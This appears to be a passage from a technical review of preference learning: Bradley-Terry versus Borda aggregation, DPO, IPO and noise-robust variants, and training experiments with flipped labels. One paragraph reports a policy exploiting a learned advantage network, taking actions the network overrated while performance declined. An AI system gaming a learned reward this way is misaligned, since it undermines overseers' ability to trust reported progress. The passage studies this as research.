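Real preferences may not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting the model then finds the win probabilities closest to the true ones, among those the model can represent. The closest probabilities minimize the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities for each pair, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often judges compare them.

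They tested this with two sets of artificial preferences, one that violated the Bradley-Terry model and one that obeyed it. Both sets had the same best-fitting scores. On the data that violated the model, increasing the number of labels from 128 to 131,072 made the scores more stable, reducing their typical error from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, against 2.8 points on the data that obeyed the model.

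Circular preferences are an extreme case. In an example that Xiao and colleagues use, each of three responses beats the next by two to one. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores are all equal, as Borda counts would be, and the model gives each response a 50% chance of beating either of the others.

When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the judges' preferences, the scores also depend on which pairs the judges compare. Before the perturbation in the running example, A's probability at a temperature of 1 is 89.0% whichever two of the three pairs are compared. After the perturbation, it is 78.3% without the pair A and C, 79.2% without B and C, and 89.0% without A and B, although every judge's preferences are the same in all three cases.

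Pukdee and colleagues also show that some set of scores reproduces the win probabilities exactly if, for a given prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently. Data made by editing bad responses into good ones may violate this condition, because each preferred response then depends on the rejected one.

### The running example

With all three pairs included and A's win probability over B at 80%, the predicted wins must add up to the observed ones for each trajectory:

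A: P(A ≻ B) + P(A ≻ C) = 0.800 + 0.988 = 1.788

B: P(B ≻ A) + P(B ≻ C) = 0.200 + 0.900 = 1.100

C: P(C ≻ A) + P(C ≻ B) = 0.012 + 0.100 = 0.112

These equations have to be solved numerically. The solution predicts that A beats B 81.0% of the time, B beats C 91.0% and A beats C 97.7%. It overestimates how often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by about one percentage point each, so the errors cancel in the win totals.

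| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry score before | 2.197 | 0 | −2.197 |
| Bradley-Terry score after | 1.741 | 0.289 | −2.029 |
| Both policies before | 89.0% | 9.9% | 1.1% |
| Bradley-Terry policy after, T = 1 | 79.5% | 18.6% | 1.8% |
| Borda policy after, T = 0.202 | 83.5% | 15.2% | 1.3% |

A's probability falls by 9.5 percentage points under Bradley-Terry and 5.5 under Borda, which equals the total variation in each case. (Using the rounded figure of 98.8% for A over C gives A 79.6% instead of 79.5%.) The KL divergence is 0.038 for Bradley-Terry and 0.014 for Borda. The Bradley-Terry policy moves further because the gap between A and B shrinks by 34% under Bradley-Terry, compared with 23% under Borda.

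A also loses more under Bradley-Terry than under Borda at other matched temperatures. It loses 4.0 points versus 2.0 if we halve both temperatures, and 8.1 versus 4.8 if we double them.

Most of the difference disappears under a fixed KL budget, where A's probability is 88.2% under Bradley-Terry and 88.4% under Borda. At a fixed temperature, A lost probability mostly because the policies became less sharp.

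The Bradley-Terry policy is also noisier. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error of A's probability is about 3.1 percentage points, twice as large as under Borda. The perturbation moves A's probability by about 3.1 standard errors under Bradley-Terry and 3.6 under Borda, so it's roughly as easy to detect with either method.

Whether the Bradley-Terry or the Borda policy is more sensitive can depend on which pair's win probability changes and how the policy change is measured. Suppose A's win probability over B stays at 90%, but B's win probability over C falls from 90% to 80%. At the original temperatures, the total variation is 0.011 for the Bradley-Terry policy and 0.020 for the Borda policy. The Borda policy moves more because B's lower count adds to A's lead, which raises A's probability by 1.7 percentage points. Under Bradley-Terry, A gains only 0.2 percentage points, but C's probability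 nearly doubles, from 1.1% to 2.1%. KL divergence gives that increase more weight, so by this measure the Bradley-Terry policy changes more, at 0.0040 compared with 0.0028 for Borda.

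## Policies trained without a score per trajectory

Unaggregated methods don't score each trajectory. With enough data, two well-known methods that train directly on comparisons lead to the same policies as Bradley-Terry scores and Borda counts, so errors in the comparisons should affect those policies in the same way. Methods that keep each person's ranking separate, or that use raw ratings, behave quite differently.

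### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that RLHF aims for:

π(X) = π₀(X) × exp(s(X)/T) / Z

Here π₀ is the starting policy and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

s(X) = T log(π(X)/π₀(X)) + T log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. Write r(X) for log(π(X)/π₀(X)), the amount by which training has raised X's log-probability. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

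P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−T(r(A) − r(B))))

Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises −log P(winner ≻ loser) over all the labels by changing the policy directly. Each set of scores, up to an added constant, corresponds to exactly one policy that gives every response some probability, and vice versa, so searching over policies finds the same optimum as searching over scores. That optimum is the Bradley-Terry policy at temperature T.

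Rafailov and colleagues assume that the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the two policies match even when the preferences do not fit it, as long as some finite scores minimise the loss. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that the optimum is unique under the same condition on wins that makes Bradley-Terry scores unique. This condition held for 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of preferences in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset.

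In the running example, DPO at a temperature of 1 therefore lowers A's probability from 89.0% to 79.5%, exactly as Bradley-Terry scores did.

A reversed label affects a policy most when the policy is already mostly right. Rafailov and colleagues' formula implies that if the policy gives trajectory A, the better one, a 99% chance of beating trajectory B, a correct label for A has a weight of 0.01 in the training update and a reversed label for B has a weight of 0.99.

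DPO can also respond to new feedback in the wrong direction. Holliday and colleagues show that it violates positive involvement, a principle from voting theory that adding a person who ranks a response first should never lower that response's chances. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, C, B, another 39 rank them C, A, B, and one ranks them C, B, A. With equal starting probabilities and a temperature of 3, DPO gives A a probability of 49.0%. Adding one person who ranks them A, B, C lowers that probability to 48.3%. The new ranking doubles B's wins from one to two, which raises B's score by about 0.7 and lowers the probabilities of both A and C. With a Borda policy that also starts with A at 49.0%, the same addition raises A's probability to 49.3%.

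### Identity preference optimization

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues introduced, replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one:

(r(winner) − r(loser) − 1/(2T))²

Each label pulls the gap between the two responses towards a fixed target. If A beats B with probability p, some labels pull the gap g = r(A) − r(B) towards 1/(2T) and others pull it towards −1/(2T). The average loss is

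p(g − 1/(2T))² + (1 − p)(g + 1/(2T))²

which is smallest at g = (p − ½)/T. The gap therefore grows in proportion to the win probability, not its log-odds, and can't exceed 1/(2T) for a single pair.

With more than two responses, the gaps also have to be consistent with each other. If every pair is equally common, the errors in A's gaps must add up to zero at the optimum, and likewise for every other response. Solving these equations gives

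r(A) = (average of P(A ≻ X) over all responses X, including A) / T + constant

This is the Borda policy with each response counted as one of its own opponents. With N responses and temperature T, it equals the Borda policy without self-comparisons at temperature T × N/(N − 1). At a matched temperature, A's probability in the running example therefore falls to 83.5% again.

Neither DPO nor IPO uses scores, but with the same labels, A loses more probability under DPO than under IPO. In this ideal case, the loss function determines the sensitivity, and calculating scores along the way makes no difference.

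IPO matches the Borda policy only if both responses in each pair come independently from the same distribution. Otherwise it finds a least-squares fit to the gaps between responses in the pairs that the judges compared. In the running example, before any change in the feedback, leaving out the comparisons between A and C raises A's probability under IPO from 89.0% to 94.9%. Under DPO it stays at 89.0%.

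### Few labels and unanimous labels

DPO, like Bradley-Terry scoring, has no finite best fit when A wins all its comparisons, so training pushes A's probability towards 100% at any temperature. Labels can easily be unanimous by chance. If A's true win probability over B is 80%, three labels will all favour A about half the time.

When the labels are unanimous, a higher temperature makes DPO more sensitive to a reversed label, even though the temperature is meant to keep the policy near its starting point. Suppose the policy initially gives trajectories A and B a probability of 50% each, A wins all five comparisons, and the temperature is 10. DPO's optimum gives A 100%. Reversing one label lowers that to 53%. Under IPO, the same reversal lowers A only from 51.2% to 50.7%.

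Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran a similar test with three responses and one label per pair, where one response beat the other two. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had moved almost all the probability to that response at every temperature they tried, while IPO stayed close to the starting policy when the temperature was high.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that the KL penalty keeps some effect in ordinary RLHF when labels are unanimous, because the separate reward model usually underfits those labels and its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The two methods can therefore react differently to a flipped label in practice, even though they have the same optimum in theory.

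Missing comparisons cause a different problem. If judges compare only trajectories A and B, both losses determine the ratio of A's probability to B's but not the probability of a third trajectory, C. For the same ratio, a policy that gives C 1% fits the labels as well as one that gives it 90%, so C's probability depends on the optimizer and the network.

One of the paper's examples is less convincing. The fourth of its four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. IPO chose the fourth response, but DPO chose the first, which beats the second 99% of the time and usually loses to the other two. The fourth has the highest Borda count, 0.75 against 0.50 for the first. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit must also rank the fourth first, and so must DPO's optimum. Unequal sampling or unfinished training probably explains the reported result.

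### Trajectories with many steps

DPO treats a whole response as one action, but a robot's trajectory contains many. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to such tasks by assuming that people judge a segment by its regret, or how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. Under a total-reward model, two segments that both miss a goal can get the same score even if one moved towards the goal and the other moved away.

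With an entropy bonus of strength α, the negative regret of an action equals α times its log-probability under the best policy. Training can therefore use

α × sum of γ^t × log π(action | state) over the segment's steps t

as the segment's score in the Bradley-Terry formula, where γ is the discount. Hejna and colleagues prove that this recovers the best policy if the regret model is true and the data are unlimited. DPO is the special case of one-step segments that start in the same state.

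A wrong label affects the probabilities of many actions at once, because each label covers whole segments, which were 64 steps long in the main experiments of Hejna and colleagues. When data are limited, many policies also fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions that do not appear in the data. To choose between them, Hejna and colleagues multiply the losing segment's sum of action log-probabilities by a number between 0 and 1. This favours policies that stay close to actions in the data, so the learned policy depends on the chosen number as well as on the labels.

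The assumption that people judge by regret seems to matter too. With small sets of real human preferences, the method scored 109 on one simulated hopping task, while two methods that learn a reward scored 89 and 87. On one walking task it scored 48, while the other two scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the one person who labelled the walking data followed prepared rules that didn't match the regret model.

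### Methods with no equivalent fixed score

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that holds its own against any rival. With a KL penalty, its optimum gives each response a probability proportional to

π₀(X) × exp(average win probability of X against the policy's own responses / T)

This resembles a Borda policy, except that the opponents change as the policy changes. In the running example, a temperature of 0.158 gives A a starting probability of 89.0%, which falls to 83.8% after the perturbation. The drop is close to the Borda policy's, although C starts at 3.5% here and at 1.1% under the Borda policy.

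When preferences are circular, greater support for a response can lower its probability under the Nash policy. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, the Nash policy gives each response a third of the probability. If A's win probability over B then rises to 70%, A's share falls to 25% and C's rises to 50%, because C beats A. Holliday and colleagues prove that this can happen only when the temperature is below a certain bound. DPO never lowers a response's probability when an existing annotator moves that response up.

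*Sign-SZPO*, by Zhang and Ying, uses comparisons without assuming a formula that links win probabilities to quality. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, and judges compare trajectories from the old and new versions. The policy then moves in the direction of the change if the new version wins the majority vote, and in the opposite direction if it loses. The size of the step doesn't depend on the margin.

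A few wrong labels therefore have no effect unless they change the majority, in which case they reverse the whole step. If judges prefer the new version 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 labels picks the right direction about 98% of the time, or about 95% if each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. Zhang and Ying guarantee only that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy. The guarantee also requires judges to compare the average quality of whole batches of trajectories, which is hard for people when the batches are large.

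### Keeping each person's ranking separate

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that aims to improve the policy for everyone. In the paper's definition, a new policy dominates the old one for a given person if its expected reward is at least as high under every reward function consistent with that person's ranking of trajectories. Moving probability from one trajectory to another preserves this guarantee if nobody ranks the second trajectory below the first.

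The algorithm goes through the people in random order. For each person, it moves probability to their favourite trajectory from the trajectories that everyone ranks below it. It then trains the policy towards the resulting probabilities.

Suppose A, B and C start with equal probabilities and one person ranks them A, B, C. The outcome, averaged over the random orders, depends heavily on the second person's ranking:

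| Second person's ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B, A, C | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| C, B, A | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If both people prefer A, then B, then C, but someone records the second person's ranking backwards, the method doesn't move any probability. If the second person instead prefers C, then B, then A, but the record lists A, B, C, the method moves all the probability to their last choice, which is worse for them than the first error.

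Adding people doesn't reduce the effect of such errors. If 100 people agree on the ranking A, B, C, reversing one person's ranking still blocks every shift and leaves A at 33% instead of 100%. Under a Borda policy with a temperature of 0.202, A's probability would fall only from 91.6% to 91.2%. Even if each person has a 5% chance of wrongly reversing A and B, the chance that at least one of 20 people does so is 64%.

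Farajzadeh and colleagues tested the method on Point Bot, a simulated robot that has to reach a goal. Both simulated rankers preferred short routes, but only the second preferred routes that avoided certain grey regions. They compared the method with training on a weighted combination of the rankers' true rewards and with self-play preference optimization, which trains on comparisons between the policy's own trajectories.

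| Method | Reward gain, ranker 1 | Reward gain, ranker 2 | Win rate over starting policy, ranker 1 | Win rate over starting policy, ranker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | 0.84 | −0.40 | 78.7% | 36.2% |
| Self-play | 1.80 | −0.22 | 96.6% | 40.8% |
| Stochastic dominance | 0.62 | 0.44 | 69.2% | 72.1% |

The gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward. Only stochastic dominance helped both rankers, though self-play gained more on an equal mixture of their rewards (1.77 against 1.09). Farajzadeh and colleagues didn't test label noise, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a wrong ranking would block a useful shift or permit a harmful one.

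### Raw ratings

A training algorithm can also use each rating directly as the trajectory's reward. With enough data and a KL penalty, the policy gives each trajectory a probability proportional to π₀(X) × exp(average rating / T). Training this way has the same effect as averaging the ratings first, so a separate averaging step is unnecessary.

An error of d in A's average rating multiplies A's odds against every other trajectory by exp(d/T). If A has a probability of 89.0% at temperature T = 1, an average rating that is one point too low reduces it to 74.9%. If only one of ten raters rates A a point too low, the probability falls to 88.0%. Unlike a flipped comparison, a rating can be wrong by a lot, for instance when someone types 1 instead of 9.

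A rater who always scores a point too high doesn't affect the policy if they rate every response to the prompt, since this adds the same constant to every score. When raters see different responses, the bias can change the policy. For example, if the generous rater scores only C and raises its average by a point, C's probability rises from 1.1% to 2.9%. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both options, so their generosity cancels out.

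*Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common model in which a rating is the true reward plus a bias and random noise. More ratings average out the noise but not the bias, which can make the wrong action look best. The paper proposes a milder model in which bias distorts the scale of the rewards but keeps their order. For example, a rater with extreme tastes might turn a true reward r between 0 and 1 into r² on average. True rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 become 0.81 and 0.64, while 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.09 and 0.04. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy's odds of choosing the better action should be 2.7 to 1 in both pairs, but they become 5.5 to 1 in the high pair and 1.6 to 1 in the low pair.

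Their theory favours comparisons when ratings are strongly biased. When comparisons are just as biased, it finds no provable advantage for them.

Some methods use only the order of the ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains a reward model to rank "good" trajectories above "neutral" ones and "neutral" ones above "bad" ones, without fixing the distances between these classes. This removes the effect of rating-scale distortions that preserve the order, but it brings back a score for each trajectory. The paper's theoretical guarantees assume that every trajectory is in the right class.

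### Correcting for a known flip rate

If we know how often labels are wrong, we can build that into the loss. Write L(A ≻ B) for the ordinary DPO loss when the label says that A won, and e for the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace it with

[(1 − e) × L(A ≻ B) − e × L(B ≻ A)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss on the clean label. If flips change A's recorded win probability to q, the corrected loss treats it as

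(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

which reverses the formula for independent flips. With a flip rate of 10%, a recorded 82% becomes 90% again.

The theory assumes a known flip rate, though Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation in practice. A wrong guess can do real harm to the learned policy. The table shows the running example before the perturbation, with unlimited data, a true flip rate of 10% on every pair and a temperature of 1.

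| Assumed flip rate | A's probability under corrected DPO |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73.7% |
| 5% | 80.2% |
| 10% | 89.0% |
| 12% | 93.5% |
| 14% | 98.6% |
| 14.5% or more | Approaches 100% |

Guessing too low leaves part of the noise in place, while above about 14.5% no finite scores fit.

Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for IPO, where a wrong guess about the noise rate does less damage. A wrong guess multiplies every gap by the same factor, as a change of temperature would. Assuming a noise rate of 14% instead of 10% raises A's probability to only 91.4%.

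The correction also makes the policy more sensitive to changes in the feedback that the correction wasn't designed for. If the recorded win probability moves by one percentage point, the corrected one moves by 1/(1 − 2e) points, which is 1.25 at an assumed flip rate of 10% and 5 at 40%. An older method, conservative DPO, adds the second loss instead of subtracting it and doesn't divide by 1 − 2e. This multiplies changes by 1 − 2e, so the policy is steadier, but it also moves win probabilities closer to 50% when the flips have already moved them that way. At a 10% flip rate, a true win probability of 90% is recorded as 82%, and conservative DPO lowers it further to 75.6%.

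With only one label per pair, the corrected loss has no minimum. At an assumed flip rate of 10%, it treats a single win as a win probability of 112.5%, so training keeps widening the gap between the two trajectories. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their error bounds by assuming that the policy's parameters are bounded. Their analysis suggests that the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, the same factor as for Borda counts.

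### Correcting individual labels

A single flip rate doesn't identify which labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows the flip rate to vary between pairs and depend on which response is better, but the ideal weights then depend on clean win probabilities, which are usually unknown. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) use the policy's own preferences to decide whether to treat each pair as correctly labelled, flipped or tied.

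*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight from 0 to 1, where 1 means the label is trusted and 0 means training should reverse it. The algorithm learns these weights along with the policy, and lowers a label's weight when the policy strongly contradicts that label.

They also prove a limit on what any such method can do. Suppose A's true win probability over B is 90%, and the only label comparing them has a 50% chance of being flipped. Even someone who knows the 90% figure will be wrong 10% of the time about whether the label was flipped.

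Correcting labels one by one can also erase real disagreement, since reversing every minority label would turn a 90% preference into a unanimous one. Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the right direction of preference even when a fixed share of labels is flipped. But the proof assumes that preferences become increasingly decisive as the dataset grows, so it allows for little lasting disagreement.

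### Worst-case losses

Worst-case methods don't need an exact flip rate. They choose the policy that does best under the most damaging change within some limit. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the limit to the whole data distribution, while *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to each pair. If the estimated win probability is q, the second method considers every value within

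√(ρ × q(1 − q))

of q, where the experimenter chooses ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a win probability of 90% could be anything from 87% to 93%. For a policy that favours A, the worst case is 87%, so training aims for that.

Near a tie, the range includes 50%, and the safest choice for an isolated pair is to keep its starting ratio. With ρ = 0.01, this happens for win probabilities between about 45% and 55%, so a change from 52% to 48% has no effect. But the range shrinks to zero width as q approaches 100%, so the method gives little protection when labels are nearly unanimous.

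*TPO* (2026) instead measures a change in the feedback by the labels it flips, and its target score gap shrinks as the permitted change grows. For example, if up to 5% of the labels on a pair could be wrong, a unanimous preference is treated as a 95% preference, and the target gap is capped at 2.9 instead of growing without limit.

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, use a worst-case score for each response. They subtract an uncertainty margin κ from the score before converting it into a probability, which multiplies the response's weight by exp(−κ/T). Responses with fewer comparisons have larger margins. In a small simulated grid world, subtracting the margin raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609 and reduced constraint violations by 73%. A language-model test was less informative because accuracy stayed at 58%.

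This penalty makes the policy more cautious about poorly tested responses, but an error in a score still changes the odds by the same factor as before. The policy also becomes sensitive to the number of comparisons, even if the win probabilities don't change. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so discarding three quarters of the comparisons doubles the margin. If one response's margin rises from 0.5 to 1 while the others stay the same, its odds at a temperature of 0.1 fall to less than 1% of what they were.

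## What training experiments found

The bounds and worked examples describe ideal policies, mostly with unlimited labels. Real training has limited labels and imperfect optimizers, so a change to the feedback that looks harmless in theory can still ruin a policy. The clearest example comes from a 2026 study by Yu, who pre-registered the main tests and the rules for judging them. On a simulated moon landing, reversing 25% of the labels at random cut the average return from 262 to 70. When about the same share was reversed, but mostly in close comparisons, the average return was 258.

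### Flipped labels on LunarLander

In LunarLander, the policy fires a craft's engines to set it down on a pad, and a return of 200 counts as solving the task. Yu's method starts eight trajectories from the same initial state. At each time step it compares every pair of trajectories still running, judging them on what happens from that moment on. Each action then gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers the action's probability:

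advantage = (wins − losses) / number of opponents

If ties count as half a win, this is twice the trajectory's Borda count, minus 1. The opponents come from the current policy, so they get stronger as the policy improves.

One trajectory may win a comparison because it was already in a better state when the method compared the two. Yu therefore also tested a version with a critic, a network that predicts the result of each comparison from the two states alone. The critic is a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same labels. Subtracting its prediction from the result leaves the part that the starting states don't explain.

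| Labels | Return without critic | Return with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent flips, 25% | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Errors near ties | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Position bias | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
| First option chosen when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

Each figure is an average over ten seeds with a 95% confidence interval. The interval of ±79 implies a standard deviation of roughly 110 across seeds, so some runs with independent flips probably still learned to land while others failed badly.

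### Why the flips did so much damage

The collapse is odd because independent flips don't change the direction of the average update. A flip rate of 25% multiplies the average update by 1 − 2 × 0.25, or one half, which should only slow training. Yu's algorithm also divides the advantages by their standard deviation before each update, which cancels a simple change of scale.

With eight trajectories running and no ties, the correct advantages have a variance of 0.43. Halving the advantages cuts this to 0.107. The random flips add a variance of (1 − 0.5²)/7, which is also 0.107, so half the variance in the advantages is noise. Errors in comparisons between nearly tied trajectories do less harm because clear comparisons, such as a landing against a crash, keep nearly their full weight.

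The critic's success is good evidence for this explanation. Yu proves that subtracting the critic's prediction leaves the average update unchanged, provided the critic has learned only from earlier batches. The critic can therefore help only by reducing variance, and the return stayed at 259 when it was used. Removing the variation caused by differences between states was apparently enough to keep the return at that level, even though the critic can't remove the randomness of the flips.

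Another of Yu's results on the same task fits less well. In a test of smaller label budgets, Yu compared each trajectory with only one other, chosen at random, at each time step, using correct labels and no critic. A single comparison is a very noisy estimate of a Borda count, so only 43% of the variation in the advantages reflects the trajectory's rank, compared with 50% under the flips. Yet the policy kept 98% of its return.

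Which trajectories receive the noise may matter. With correct labels, the best of the eight trajectories wins every comparison. When 25% of labels are flipped, it loses most of its seven comparisons about 7% of the time, and training then makes its actions less likely. If only one opponent is still running, it loses that single comparison 25% of the time, with the same effect. Variance is still the best explanation for the collapse, but the total amount of variance probably isn't the only factor.

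The position-bias result is also puzzling. If the order is random for every pair, position bias amounts to independent flips, so it should have lowered the return as much as independent flips at the same rate. Yu's simulated bias lowered the return only to 250, so it probably acted differently, perhaps by mostly flipping comparisons between trajectories of similar quality.

### Easier and harder tasks

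Yu also ran a much simpler test in which the policy makes a single choice among five options. With 30% of the labels flipped, the policy still settled on the best option in all 20 seeds in three of the four versions of the task. In the fourth version, one option won 90% of its comparisons but had a lower average reward because its rare losses were large. The policy always chose a worse option in that version, with or without flipped labels. Flipped labels seem harmless when the task is short enough for the errors to average out.

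Results on Acrobot, the swinging-arm task, differed from those on LunarLander. With the critic, the average return was −86 on correct labels and −101 with 25% independent flips, and no seed failed in either case. Position bias lowered the average to −142, with one seed in ten ending below −400. When the simulated judge chose the first option whenever it was unsure, the average fell to −177 and two seeds ended below −400. These lower averages depend on very few failed seeds, and the version without the critic had one such failure even on correct labels.

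None of the six tests of correlated noise found a significant benefit from the critic, although Yu had predicted that its advantage would persist under position bias. Yu advises against worrying about errors near ties, because both they and position bias add variance without changing direction. The experiments support this fairly well for errors near ties, but the Acrobot results are a reason for caution about position bias.

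### Win rates and reward models on correct labels

Yu also compared win rates with a Bradley-Terry reward model, which learned a reward for each step from the same comparisons. Yu then trained a policy on those rewards with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits the size of each policy update.

| Task | Win rate | Win rate with critic | Reward model | Comparisons the reward model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
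| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

The reward model was significantly worse only on LunarLander, where it reproduced about 70% of the comparisons. A sum of per-step rewards apparently describes that task poorly.

All these labels were correct, so the comparison doesn't test noise. Although the reward model did worse in the LunarLander row, reward models might cope better with flipped labels. Yu's reward model trained on comparisons from the last five updates and could average errors across them, while the method without a critic used each batch only once.

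A related experiment shows the danger of relying on a fitted model alone. Yu used a network trained on the comparisons to supply the advantage directly, in place of the observed wins and losses. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the policy improved fastest at first, but after about 1.2 million steps it got steadily worse, finishing at 798 and 522, far below the other methods. The network's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67% throughout the decline. It didn't reveal the problem because it was measured on states, and the policy had learned to take actions that the network overrated.

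### Judges that compare and judges that score

Simulated flips stand in for the mistakes of real judges. To examine real mistakes, Yu wrote 2,046 text descriptions of LunarLander trajectories and gave them to two language models. Each model scored the descriptions from 0 to 10, compared some of them in pairs, and ranked them in groups. The table shows how often the resulting order of a pair matched the simulator's reward, with a tie counting as half right.

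| Judge | Scoring | Ranking a group | Comparing two | Pairs tied on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Comparing and ranking were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scoring. The stronger model, Flash, was better at ranking but worse at scoring because it used few of the available scores, giving 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0.

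Much of the advantage seems to come from breaking these ties. Without the tied pairs, the scores put the better trajectory first about 63% of the time for Flash-Lite and 61% for Flash, not far below the figures for ranking. This small gap understates the benefit of comparing, though, because the pairs with different scores were probably easier than average. When the true difference was large, comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate, but every format was close to chance when the difference was small.

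Some of the disagreement came from the simulator's questionable rules about what counts as a landing, so these figures understate how well the judges followed their instructions.

### Training with a language-model judge

Yu then trained policies on Flash-Lite's rankings. The task, LunarLeft, also requires the craft to finish on the left half of the pad. Flash-Lite's instructions included this requirement, but the simulator's ordinary reward does not. Before training, Flash-Lite picked the left landing in 98% of pairs where one craft landed on each side.

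In the first attempt, the policies from all five seeds crashed in every episode. Early in training, nearly every comparison is between two crashes, and the initial check hadn't covered such pairs. The descriptions also left out speed and leg contact, so the judge couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added both and tried again.

| Training signal | Seeds | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, if not crashed |
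|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Correct comparisons | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge, first descriptions | 5 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

Trained on the judge's feedback, the craft learned the new requirement almost perfectly but did not learn to land reliably. The remaining 43% of episodes ran out of time. Yu attributes the poor landing rate to the judge's 53% accuracy in comparing crashes of nearly equal quality, which is barely above chance.

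The harm from errors near ties depends on the share of comparisons that are near ties, which changes as the policy learns. These errors hardly mattered in the simulation, where about 75% of labels were correct overall and there were enough clear comparisons to guide the policy. In LunarLeft, by contrast, the judge agreed with the correct labels only 60% to 69% of the time during training. If its errors were independent, matching the precision of correct labels would take 7 to 25 times as many comparisons. Few comparisons are clear when nearly every trajectory crashes.

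Yu used the version without the critic here. Adding the critic is an obvious next experiment, since it rescued training from independent flips.

The two attempts with the judge also show that overall accuracy is a poor predictor of how well the policies perform. The fuller descriptions raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes only from 74% to 78%, but the policies went from never landing to landing 27% of the time. The first judge's mistakes were systematic because it lacked the information to reward a slower descent, so asking it more often wouldn't have helped.

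### Self-play and reward models

An earlier paper, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), did test a win-rate method and a Bradley-Terry reward model under the same noise. The paper introduced the win-rate method, self-play preference optimization, which compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones. The trajectory's average result, again a Borda count but against a changing set of opponents, becomes its reward and is split equally among its steps.

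Swamy and colleagues reversed labels independently at several rates on simulated robot tasks, using ten seeds. With the noisy labels, self-play did about as well as the reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. With correct labels, it had matched or beaten the reward model on a number of tasks, so the noise seems to have hurt self-play more.

They had expected this, because a reward model learns from many comparisons at once and averages out their errors. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because self-play also averages, over a queue of 100 trajectories in these experiments. At a flip rate of 20%, the flips would add noise with a standard deviation of only 0.08 to a reward that runs from −1 to 1. A reward model has the further advantage that it can apply what it learns about one trajectory to similar ones.

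The comparison also favoured the reward model, which kept learning from new trajectory comparisons throughout training. Ordinary RLHF usually fits the model first and then freezes it. When Swamy and colleagues froze theirs partway through training, performance fell consistently. The reward model may also have had more labels, since the experiment with correct labels used about 2.5 million queries for it and 1 million for self-play.

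The evidence on Borda-type methods is mixed. Without a critic, independently flipped comparisons can hurt them badly, and in Swamy and colleagues' tests a reward model performed better. Yu's best results under noise came from a combination of the two, which computed the advantage from observed wins and losses and used a Bradley-Terry model to reduce its variance.

### Flipped labels in fixed datasets

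The policies in Yu's and Swamy's studies received new labels throughout training. A LunarLander run in Yu's study could use about seven million labels, so new ones soon outweighed any label flipped by chance. Many practical systems instead train on a fixed set of comparisons, where wrong labels remain uncorrected.

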